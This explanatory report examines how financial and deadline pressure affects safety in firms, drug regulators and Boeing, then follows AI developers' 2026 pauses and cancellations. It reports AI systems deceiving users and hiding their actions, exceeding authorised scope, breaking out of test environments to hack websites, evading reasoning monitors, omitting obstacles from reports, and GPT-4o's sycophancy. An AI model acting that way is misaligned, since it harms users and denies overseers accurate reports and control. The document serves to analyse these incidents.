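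Companies that beat their forecasts comfortably had fewer injuries than those that only just met them. This counts against the explanation that busy factories simply produce both higher profits and more injuries. Poor management isn't an obvious explanation either, since badly run companies should be more common among those that missed their forecasts. But the study can't separate the pressure to meet a forecast from success in meeting it. Companies that missed by a cent had probably felt the same pressure, yet they are in the comparison group. If they also cut corners on safety, the true effect of pressure is larger than 12 percent. Companies also report their own injuries, and those trying hard to look good may leave some out.

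The link was weaker where injuries had consequences for the company that its managers would notice. Among the companies under pressure, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8 percent lower in states with expensive compensation insurance. They were also lower at companies that relied on government contracts, where a bad safety record can disqualify a bidder. In the formula for the stopping threshold, these companies bear a larger share of the harm, s. Unionised workplaces differ from others in many ways, so no single comparison proves much, but all three differences are in the direction the formula predicts.

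Later researchers have found similar patterns with other kinds of pressure and harm. Qian, Crilly and colleagues (2023), cited in UCLA Anderson Review, found injury rates 10 percent higher at companies targeted by short sellers, who profit when a share price falls. Thomas, Yao and colleagues (2022) found that companies close to their earnings forecasts released 15 percent more toxic material.

It is less clear that private ownership would help. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, 86 percent of private companies said they would cut discretionary spending to meet a target, compared with 80 percent of listed ones, though only 46 private companies took part. But UCLA Anderson Review describes research from 2020 in which worker safety improved in the two years after private-equity firms took listed companies private. This may be because the companies no longer had to meet quarterly forecasts,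 or because the new owners planned to sell them again and buyers would inspect their safety records. An unlisted AI developer preparing to sell shares could likewise have reason to be careful, provided that investors examine its safety record as closely as its growth.

### Debt

Lenders can also pressure a company. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) found that companies with more debt, or a higher risk of financial distress, were more likely to recall a product, and that their recalls were more frequent and more severe.

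Bad managers might both borrow too much and make bad products. Kini and colleagues therefore used two events that cut cash flow across whole industries for reasons outside any one company's control. Their evidence makes it more likely that the shortage of money caused some of the product failures, although the indebted companies may still have been worse run than others when the shortage began. A later study, *Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, describes the mechanism as underinvestment.

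A recall shows both that a product was defective and that the company was willing to admit it. Xie found that carmakers with debt to refinance tend to postpone large recalls, so counting recalls may understate how many defects indebted companies have. Underinvestment also causes harm long before a release decision. An AI developer short of cash might never have to decide what to do about an anomaly, because it had already cut the team that would have found it.

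### Deadlines without shareholders

Drug regulators have no share price, so studying them can help show whether a deadline alone makes people less careful. In 1992, Congress let the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collect fees from drug companies and gave it deadlines in return. The agency had to review nine out of ten new drugs on time. The limit was six months for priority drugs, such as those for serious conditions, and twelve months for the rest, cut to ten after 1997. If the agency fell behind, it risked losing tens of millions of dollars in fees.

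Deadlines clearly affected when the FDA approved drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the timing of 1,034 approvals from 1950 to 2008. Under the deadlines, a priority drug still waiting for approval was about eight times as likely to get it in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to a twelfth of its peak. No such peak existed before 1992, and when the standard deadline moved from twelve months to ten, the surge in approvals moved with it.

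Whether deadlines made the FDA's decisions worse is disputed. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) reported more safety problems among drugs that the FDA had approved shortly before a deadline. The FDA replied that their data contained mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter acknowledged the mistakes but stood by the conclusion, and said that the agency's records had errors too. In his revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline had a 15 percent chance of a severe safety problem. That is about 13 drugs, so reclassifying a few could change the result.

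Two studies from 2017 disagree on whether drug review times are linked to later problems. *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, by Schick, Miller and colleagues, found no link. A boxed warning is a prominent safety warning on a drug's label. Schick, Miller and colleagues were FDA officials, as RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, reported, and two of them had signed the agency's 2008 reply. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, by Downing, Shah and colleagues, did find a link. The table compares both studies' results with those of Carpenter and colleagues.

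| Study | Drugs | Later problem | Result for approvals near a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | New boxed warning | 3.27 times the odds |
| Carpenter and colleagues | 337 | Withdrawal for safety | 6.92 times the odds |
| Schick and colleagues | 219 | Boxed warning or withdrawal | No association |
| Downing and colleagues | 222 | Boxed warning, withdrawal or safety communication | 1.90 times the rate |

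An odds ratio of 3.27 would raise a 10 percent chance of a boxed warning to about 27 percent. The figure for withdrawals is less certain because withdrawals are rare. Schick and colleagues counted 11, and Downing and colleagues counted 3.

The FDA officials' result doesn't rule out a sizeable effect. At most 41 of their drugs had a serious problem. If a third of the drugs had won approval near a deadline, and this doubled the risk of a serious problem, a study of that size would miss the effect about a third of the time.

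Fast review itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Downing and colleagues found that drugs reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the usual rate of safety problems, and ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) also treats faster approval as compatible with safety. Easy cases probably go through quickly, while doubtful ones are still under review at the deadline. Drugs approved near a deadline might therefore be riskier because they were doubtful from the start. More time would help only if it could settle the doubts. Carpenter and colleagues suspect it could, because the last stage of a review covers the wording of warnings and plans for managing risks. Schick and colleagues think many later problems weren't visible in the data reviewers had.

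Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, avoided much of this difficulty by using dates unrelated to a drug's risk. December accounted for 15 percent of US approvals and 21 percent of those in their foreign sample, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly. They knew of no regulator with a December quota, and the FDA's financial year ends in September. US approvals also rose in the week before Thanksgiving, and Asian approvals rose before Lunar New Year, but neither rose before the other region's holiday. The most likely explanation is that officials wanted to finish pending work before the holidays or the end of the year.

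The December drugs later drew about 20 percent more reports of adverse effects than comparable drugs, and the excess was larger in years when December was especially crowded. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more reports in the United States but not in Europe. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that companies had timed their riskiest applications to fall due in December. With the fullest set of controls, the US estimate is compatible with anything from no difference to about 50 percent more reports. The European estimate is more precise, at 6 to 32 percent more.

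Their estimate of the human cost is much less certain. About 77 drugs are approved each December in the United States and the European Union, and a typical drug receives 1,200 reports. Twenty percent more would mean about 18,500 extra reports a year. In the US data, 7.6 percent of reports involve a death, which gives about 1,400 deaths a year, and other assumptions raise the figure to 9,000. But a report shows only that somebody suspected the drug. Cohen and colleagues also couldn't count the patients who benefited. If regulators are normally too cautious, a hurried approval could do more good than harm, though that would be a weak reason to be less cautious only in December.

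An official who wants to finish a review could also reject the drug, but nobody can identify the injuries that a rejection prevented. Cohen and colleagues suggest that approvals are more attractive because people judge regulators by how many drugs they approve, while the harm appears years later. Among the drugs that Downing and colleagues studied, the first safety problem typically took 4.2 years to emerge.

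Cohen and colleagues propose capping each month's approvals at twice the recent average, or holding December's approvals for a second review in January. Neither proposal involves money, because money wasn't the cause. If AI staff respond to deadlines the same way, a developer that announces a launch for its annual conference may test less carefully even when its investors would forgive a delay.

### Boeing's 737 MAX

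The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the airliners crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. The majority staff of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2020) found that Boeing was under "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with Airbus's new A320neo. This pressure led Boeing to cut costs and protect its production schedule, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Airlines that didn't want to wait for the MAX could buy the A320neo instead, so a delay would have hurt Boeing far more than travellers.

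The aircraft had new software, MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading. Boeing assumed that pilots who didn't know the software could cope if it malfunctioned. But in one of Boeing's own simulator tests, a company test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to the fault, while federal guidelines assumed a response within four seconds. The pilot called the result catastrophic. The committee found that Boeing had withheld this result from its customers and from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft.

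After the first crash, in October 2018, a serious defect was plainly much more likely, but the aircraft kept flying. Regulators around the world grounded it only after the second, in March 2019, and the FAA didn't lift its order until November 2020. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses in the billions of dollars. The company learned only after the crashes that avoiding a delay had been very expensive.

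AirlineRatings' *Is the US congressional report on the 737 MAX flawed?* disputes that commercial pressure was to blame. It calls that finding the report's most glaring error and complains that the investigators relied heavily on the general press. The committee also blamed engineers' faulty assumptions, management's lack of transparency and the FAA, according to Shepardson (2020) in *Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes*. Planemakers always compete, usually without a disaster, and a single case can't show what Boeing would have done without a close rival.

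The remedy depends on which of these causes mattered most. If the schedule left engineers too little time, a later delivery date would have helped. If they sincerely misjudged how pilots would react, Boeing needed to test the software on ordinary airline crews, and a smaller penalty for delay would have helped little unless Boeing used the extra time for those tests. Concealment is harder to fix. Boeing already had the simulator result, and it could have withheld the results of further tests too, unless the FAA or the airlines had a right to see them.

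## What happened when AI developers held a model back?

Unlike Boeing, which kept the 737 MAX in service after its first crash, OpenAI and Anthropic held models back several times in the second half of 2026. There is little sign that either developer lost much as a result. OpenAI was selling a successor to its cancelled model about seven weeks later, and Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay. Chipmakers and one of OpenAI's investors had the clearest losses, after the two developers' chief executives called for the whole industry to slow down.

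### GPT-6.1 Astra

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026. On 28 September, the day before OpenAI's developer conference, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the company had scrapped it. The model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision in an interview with the newspaper. In tests, the new model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was more deceptive, and tried to hide what it had or hadn't done during a task (interview summarised in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). It also did worse on what OpenAI calls "scope authorization". The newspaper reported that the model pushed ahead without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even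 when this might be unsafe (quoted in Reece, 2026, *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations*). These faults are worse together, because a user can correct an agent that oversteps only if the agent admits to it.

This was a clearer warning than one odd result in 2,000 runs, because OpenAI could compare the model with its predecessor and found it worse on both counts. The remaining doubt was how much harm the faults would do in real use. No regulator seems to have ordered the halt. Jackson called the decision "seemingly unilateral" and thought a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

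Some news organisations reported that OpenAI had cancelled the model, while AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) called it a delay. Both descriptions fit, since OpenAI never released this version but kept its base model for later versions.

Two circumstances made the halt easier. OpenAI had a substitute ready. On 29 September it launched GPT-6.1 Sol, a smaller model whose performance was close to GPT-6 Astra's and which cost a fifth as much to use (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price*). OpenAI had also just faced weeks of fierce criticism because its models had broken out of test environments and hacked into commercial and government websites, as Euronews' *OpenAI postpones release of latest AI model over security concerns* (2026) recounts. Another incident would probably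 have brought a harsher response. In the formula for the stopping threshold, the substitute reduced D, the cost of delay, and the criticism increased s, OpenAI's expected share of the harm.

### What the halt cost OpenAI

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the news of the cancellation. GPT-6.1 Astra had been due in October, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer than planned for a better Astra model.

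Anthropic released its own new flagship, Claude Fable 5.2, during the gap, on 9 November, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Without the halt, OpenAI would have had the newer flagship for between nine and 39 days before that date, but instead Anthropic had the newer one for eight days.

Prices fell as well. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol*, notes that GPT-6.2 Astra cost 20 percent less than GPT-6 Astra, matching the price of Fable 5.2, which was also 20 percent cheaper than its predecessor. OpenAI may have cut its price partly to win back customers, but the two companies were already competing on price before the halt. Reece, a software developer, wrote on the day of the news that some users had already moved to Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for its price and its quality, which was close to the top model's. Even if the users who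 threatened on social media to switch did so, a count of the customers OpenAI lost that autumn would include people who left for other reasons.

It is less clear whether the extra time fixed the problem. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, an improvement in scope authorization. They did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests, but were more likely to leave known obstacles, such as a missing file, out of their reports. These omissions resemble the deception that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra, although omitting a problem is milder than lying about it. OpenAI added instructions to Codex that substantially reduce the omissions.

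The similar scores did not reassure Mowshowitz (2026), whose *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* comments on the safety report OpenAI published with the models. He already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested, so similar scores could hide a decline in alignment. In some tests it was better at evading the monitors that read its reasoning.

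In the second section's example, a delay has an 80 percent chance of fixing a defect. The GPT-6.1 case suggests that repairs can also be partial. OpenAI seems to have reversed one regression and reduced the other in seven weeks. The cost looks modest for a company that had a substitute to sell.

### OpenAI's training pauses

OpenAI paused training twice, the first time after its models had already caused damage. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped running its frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then reviewed each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

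On 7 August OpenAI decided that its next model, Astra, might have reached the "critical" level of cyberattack capability. Three days later, news broke that it had halted some "internal activities" with the model, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a report on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu. Axios said in *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

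On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. The pause was over before customers heard about it. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold while staff tried smaller ones and looked for evidence that the safeguards worked. The new monitoring also required ongoing computing power, which OpenAI estimated at about 20 percent of the amount used by the activity being monitored.

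Astra itself was delayed only briefly. OpenAI released it as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The company had decided 27 days earlier that the model might be critically dangerous, so the extra safety testing took at most 27 days.

The second pause came in late September. On Friday the 25th, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer. Condon describes two of the incidents. Agents found developer keys that gave access to Department of Education data, though they collected only public information. Others took freely available material from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being asked to. Transluce, which evaluates AI systems, added that agents apparently from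 OpenAI had tried and failed to hack an Education Department website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

Within hours, OpenAI stopped training its latest models. In August it had reported a pause of known length, but this time it gave no end date and said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. It also expected to "hit pause" again. A conditional pause suits an unsolved problem better than a pause of fixed length does, but customers and suppliers can't plan around it.

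The first full trading day after the second pause was Monday, 28 September, when the news about GPT-6.1 Astra also broke. Jackson assumed that OpenAI had seen investors reacting badly to safety concerns, including the slide in Asian chip stocks, before it announced the cancellation. If so, the cancellation did not cause the slide. Any fall later that Monday would be hard to attribute to one announcement or the other.

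Both pauses followed incidents, so they show how OpenAI responds to harm rather than to an ambiguous test result. A commentator known as Roon, whom many believe to be an OpenAI researcher, made a similar complaint about the summer's pauses, writing "Next time let's do it proactively" in a post quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

### Anthropic's earlier halts

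Anthropic had tried a milder halt in the spring, when it gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities. About a month later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to vetted teams that protect critical infrastructure, according to The New Claw Times (2026). A limited release brings in some revenue and lets defenders use the model before attackers can. Because OpenAI also restricted its model, customers Anthropic turned away couldn't simply buy something similar from its closest rival.

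At the start of September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. Two incidents reported in late July had prompted the pause. In one, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic found that the model had continued to treat its environment as a simulation even after encountering evidence that it was on the live internet.

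Anthropic announced its pause about two weeks after OpenAI disclosed its own. The carmakers' record suggests that following a rival is cheaper than going first. AI developers rarely get that chance, but these two companies had suffered the same kind of incident within weeks of each other. More than 1,100 employees of leading developers had also signed an open letter asking the US government to help build a way to slow AI development, and some people in the industry saw the pauses as a direct result.

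Anthropic also held back models without announcing it at the time, so outsiders had nothing to penalise. In a November essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not yet good enough, which delayed some launches. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Johnson (2026) quotes Amodei describing these as "costly delays" in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

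### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of making a model, so customers would feel the effect only months later. Some headlines loosely called the delay a pause in the model's release.

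A six-week delay matters more in AI than in most industries. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports Amodei's remark that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose half of it. METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks of lost progress in late 2026 would equal about 12 weeks in late 2025, although Anthropic continued its other research during the delay. It was also moving more than 100 additional employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which would slow it further.

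Investors appeared to approve of the pause. Anthropic's shares opened about 7 percent higher, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They closed at $106.45, up 15.9 percent on the day, and kept the gain over the following days. By 4 December they were about 45 percent above the offer price of $83, or roughly $120, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

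There are several reasons to doubt that the delay caused the rise. If it did, the rise would be strong evidence against a market penalty for halting.

Anthropic had found no new defect. Amodei described the decision as proactive and said no particular incident had prompted it. Investors therefore learned only about the delay, and perhaps that the company felt secure enough to accept one.

Over the preceding weekend, rumours had also spread in the industry that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption with AI. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought them exaggerated. But investors who believed them had a reason to pay more for the shares whatever happened to the next model.

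The shares also began trading only on 19 November, and the six trading days before 30 November are far too few to estimate an abnormal return. Early trading was volatile too. The shares rose 17 percent on the first day, then fell below the offer price within a week, according to *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*, by Terrats (2026) in *Fortune*. That is a drop of more than 14 percent from the first close, nearly as large as the later jump.

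The timing of the gain raises another doubt. Amodei's essay was public by the time the market opened, and prices usually adjust to such news within minutes, but more than half of the day's gain came after the opening. Investors may have needed time to work through an essay of more than 4,000 words that also proposed new legislation, or they may have been responding to something else.

The rise shows at most that a six-week delay without a known defect did not severely damage a newly listed AI company. Judging by other industries, a fall of around 5 percent would have been unsurprising, but any penalty here was too small to detect amid the other news.

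### The sell-off of 14 September

The clearest market losses followed a call to slow down rather than a halted release. Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to give safety measures time to catch up, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, backed him. On Monday, shares in companies that supply or finance AI fell around the world.

Shares in SoftBank, a Japanese investment group with a large stake in OpenAI, fell about 11 percent. The memory-chip makers SK Hynix and Kioxia each fell 6.4 percent, and Samsung Electronics fell 4.1 percent. In Europe, the chip-equipment makers ASML and ASM International fell 6 and 10 percent, and Siemens Energy, which makes turbines for data centres, fell more than 8 percent. In New York, Nvidia fell 3.3 percent and the Philadelphia index of semiconductor shares fell nearly 6 percent. These figures come from *血流成河！芯片产业链蒸发超5000亿美元，特朗普大怒，AI“刹车”风暴如何演绎*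 (樊, 2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which put the total loss in semiconductors and AI hardware at more than $500 billion.

Traders were assuming, perhaps wrongly, that developers will need fewer chips if they improve their models more slowly. An analyst at Tiger Brokers argued that future demand would depend less on how often developers train new models than on how heavily people use the existing ones. Deutsche Bank doubted that companies would hold back while their rivals kept investing.

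Other news also depressed shares that day. Saudi Arabia had shut a major oil pipeline after an attack, and oil prices rose more than 3 percent, according to AP's *Asian are mixed and OpenAI investor SoftBank shares plunge* (2026). An investment strategist at Saxo told Yicai that the Middle East crisis had pushed up oil prices and US bond yields, making investors less tolerant of bad news. Higher yields tend to hurt expensive growth shares most, because much of their value depends on profits far in the future.

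But oil and interest rates can't explain most of the fall. Share indexes in Hong Kong, Shanghai and Australia rose slightly that Monday, and Japan's Nikkei lost only 0.8 percent. If SoftBank normally moves twice as much as the Nikkei, its expected return was −1.6 percent and its abnormal return about −9.6 percent. Some of that loss, however, came from Altman also telling *Fortune* that weekend that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, which meant SoftBank would have to wait longer to cash in its investment.

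OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chief executives had caused the alarm, had no listed shares that could fall. The earlier formula does not include a supplier's loss in the developer's D, so calling for a slowdown costs a developer less than the headlines implied. The losses could still reach the developers indirectly. SoftBank would have less to invest after a lasting fall in its shares, and chipmakers with half-built factories have reason to lobby against a slower pace. President Trump, who had placed much political hope in the industry, attacked Amodei's statement the same day and later told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

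Despite the sell-off, Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record. Its chief executive had publicly argued for slower progress two months earlier.

A general slowdown also differs from a halt by one company. If OpenAI stops alone, its customers can move to Anthropic, and the chips they use may run in another company's data centre. In a general slowdown, no developer falls behind its competitors, but suppliers may sell less. The losses of 14 September are therefore better evidence of who would lose money in a coordinated slowdown than of the penalty for halting a single release.

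### Delays over poor performance

In 2025 two listed companies postponed AI products because the products did not work well enough. Apple announced in March that a more personal version of its voice assistant, Siri, would take longer than planned. It had presented the new Siri features the previous June and used them to advertise new iPhones, but they were not reliable enough to release. In May, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta had delayed Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 family, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough.

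Apple's shares fell on the next trading day, but technology shares in general were falling steeply, so little of the drop can safely be attributed to Siri. Meta's shares fell on the day of the report.

Customers also sued Apple, accusing it of selling phones by advertising features that did not exist, and shareholders later sued over what the company had told them about its progress. These suits concerned Apple's promises rather than the delay. A company that had advertised nothing could have taken the same extra time without giving anyone grounds to sue. The same applies to safety halts, so a cautious developer has a reason not to advertise a model before its final tests.

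The cases can't show whether markets punish delays over weak products but forgive delays over safety. The companies that delayed for performance were publicly traded, but neither of the two that stopped for safety was before 19 November 2026, so nobody could observe a fall in their share prices. The table lists the cases.

| Case | Stated reason | Length | Market reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's Siri, March 2025 | Not reliable enough | Indefinite at first | Shares fell along with the technology sector |
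| Meta's Behemoth, May 2025 | Too little improvement | Months or longer | Shares fell |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | Hacking ability | Limited release | Anthropic unlisted |
| OpenAI's first training pause, summer 2026 | Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking ability | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI unlisted |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions by its models | Several weeks | Anthropic unlisted |
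| Joint call to slow down, September 2026 | Safety measures lagging behind | No halt | SoftBank −11%, semiconductor index −6% |
| OpenAI's second training pause, September 2026 | Agents' behaviour on government websites | Until safeguards were ready | OpenAI unlisted; reports of a slide in Asian chip shares |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Deception and exceeding permission | Never released; successor after 50 days | OpenAI unlisted |
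| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Higher safety standard, no incident | At least six weeks | Anthropic +15.9% |

### Publicity, or cover for weak products?

Some observers don't believe the stated reasons. The investor Michael Burry, who bet against the American housing market before 2008, wrote after the September essays that large AI companies use such warnings to hold down smaller competitors. Brian Jacobsen, an economist at Annex Wealth Management, also suspected the leading companies of protecting their position, and wanted evidence rather than fear. Trump made nearly the opposite complaint, that no industry leader had ever before asked for rules that could put it out of business.

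Pleasing investors seems an unlikely motive for the halts. OpenAI stopped training twice and cancelled a model in a season when it had put off its share sale, and the previous safety announcement had cost its backer SoftBank a tenth of its value in a day. According to Axios, some of Anthropic's investors had wanted Amodei to tone down his warnings, though another investor found them credible. Publicity also seems an unlikely motive for the quiet halts, because a company that wanted attention would have announced them at the time.

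The November delay fits the suspicion better. Anthropic had no new incident to respond to, it announced the delay in a long public essay, and its shares rose. Safety researchers were also attacking the company. Days before its market debut, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. A delay would have been a reasonable answer to these critics even if it did little for safety. But waiting also put Anthropic at a real disadvantage, since its closest rivals could keep training.

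Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) gives a different account of the publicity. It describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a careful practice, wins recruits and customers because of it, and so pushes its rivals to copy it. On this view, a halt should bring good publicity, because otherwise nobody would imitate it. Amodei adds that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the company sometimes does the right thing despite short-term losses, but says that at other times it doesn't. He also objects that a company that races to stay ahead so that others will copy its caution makes them race too.

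The other suspicion is that "safety" is an excuse for holding back a disappointing model. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at working without supervision, and OpenAI released a cheaper model of similar ability to GPT-6 Astra the next day. Perhaps GPT-6.1 Astra was not enough of an advance to justify its price. Reece had the narrower suspicion that OpenAI had arranged the newspaper interview so that nobody would expect the model at the conference.

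The test results suggest that the company's explanation was not just a cover story for a dull product. The company had not yet announced a release date, so it could have hidden one by renaming it or saying nothing. Instead, when lawmakers were already asking about rogue agents, it told a national newspaper that its model deceived people, which was more damaging to admit than a delay of a few weeks.

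But safety faults and quality faults overlap more than either side of this argument assumes. A business that lets an agent handle its accounts doesn't want one that skips steps and hides it, whatever the business thinks about the long-term dangers of AI. OpenAI could have lost customers by releasing GPT-6.1 Astra as well as by halting it, so commercial pressure partly favoured halting. It would not have done so for a model that served its users well but made cyberattacks easier.

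The sceptics' case survives in a more modest form, because a company that chooses when to halt can pick times when it would lose little business. Nolan observed in September that the two companies seemed to be competing to look the most attentive to safety, while taking care not to slow down so much that they lost customers. The record of 2026 is consistent with that. The halts with a known length lasted weeks, OpenAI had a cheaper model ready when it cancelled its best one, and Anthropic delayed a model that customers were not yet expecting. In February, when it was under less public pressure, Anthropic had weakened an earlier commitment to pause development if it discovered certain capabilities. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, welcomed the summer's pauses but wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" in place of "ad hoc decisions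 to slow down".

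## What happened when AI developers released despite warning signs?

When OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, it had test scores showing that the model was worse than its predecessor. Seventeen months earlier, it had released a ChatGPT update when the main evidence against it was some testers' feeling that something was off. The update flattered users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Other developers have released despite clearer objections, some facing a launch deadline and some not. The penalties have had little to do with how clear the warning was. Alphabet, Google's parent company, suffered the largest, losing about $100 billion in market value in a day over a mistake that nobody seems to have noticed beforehand.

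### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's main model, and 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main training signal, which had limited flattery.

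Before OpenAI released the new version of GPT-4o, the automated tests generally looked good, including those on behaviour, and a small group of trial users seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and style, and nobody identified the problem as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. Staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, but the release process had no test for it.

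In its second account, OpenAI says it had to choose between good scores and a subjective impression, and it went with the scores because trial users had responded well. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the tests and the user trial over the people who had talked to the model.

The trial deserved less weight than it got. Training had just rewarded the model for answers that users rate highly, and the trial then measured whether users liked its answers. A flattering model would pass as easily as a better one, so the good result was almost no evidence against flattery, although it may have been fair evidence about other things.

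OpenAI's two accounts don't mention a deadline, a rival or revenue, though the company had reason to leave commercial pressure out. OpenAI expected the update to be fairly subtle, so it hadn't announced it, and few customers would have noticed a two-week delay. A market penalty for halting is still a poor explanation of this release. Commercial interests may have influenced the earlier choice of what to measure, since a company that sells subscriptions naturally wants to know what users like, but nothing in either account confirms this.

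OpenAI called the release "the wrong call". Whether it looked wrong at the time depends on how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine, which OpenAI hasn't published. Suppose that 5 updates in 100 have a serious fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 and about 20 of the 95 sound ones. An update that makes them uneasy then has a one-in-six chance of a serious fault. If a bad update harms the company ten times as much as a delay, and a delay has an even chance of finding the fault, the company should wait only when the chance of a fault is above 20 percent, so it does better to release. If a bad update does twenty times as much harm, the threshold falls to 10 percent and the company should wait. Twenty times seems closer to the truth for an update that nobody was expecting.

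By Sunday, 27 April, two days after finishing the rollout, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, and the next day it began withdrawing the release. In its first account, OpenAI blamed the problem on paying too much attention to short-term feedback. It did not disclose until its second account, on 2 May, that testers had raised concerns.

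In the second account, OpenAI also promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was a proxy measurement or a tester's impression and the user trial looked good. It said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Until then, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, not to stop releases. Deception was one of the two reasons it gave for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra, so the promise seems to have had some effect.

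The immediate commercial harm to OpenAI was small. It had no publicly traded shares, it had the earlier version ready to restore, and there is no sign that many customers left. Some users liked the qualities that critics objected to. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained that it soon brought the older model back for paying customers.

The later consequences are harder to attribute to the April update. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on the update was prompted by a newspaper investigation of people whose mental state deteriorated after long conversations with a chatbot. From August 2025, bereaved families sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged suicides, and the company denied responsibility in the first of those cases. But the suits concern conversations over many months, most of them outside the few days when the withdrawn update was in use.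 A court could hold OpenAI liable for how it built GPT-4o without ruling on that update.

### Bing and Bard in 2023

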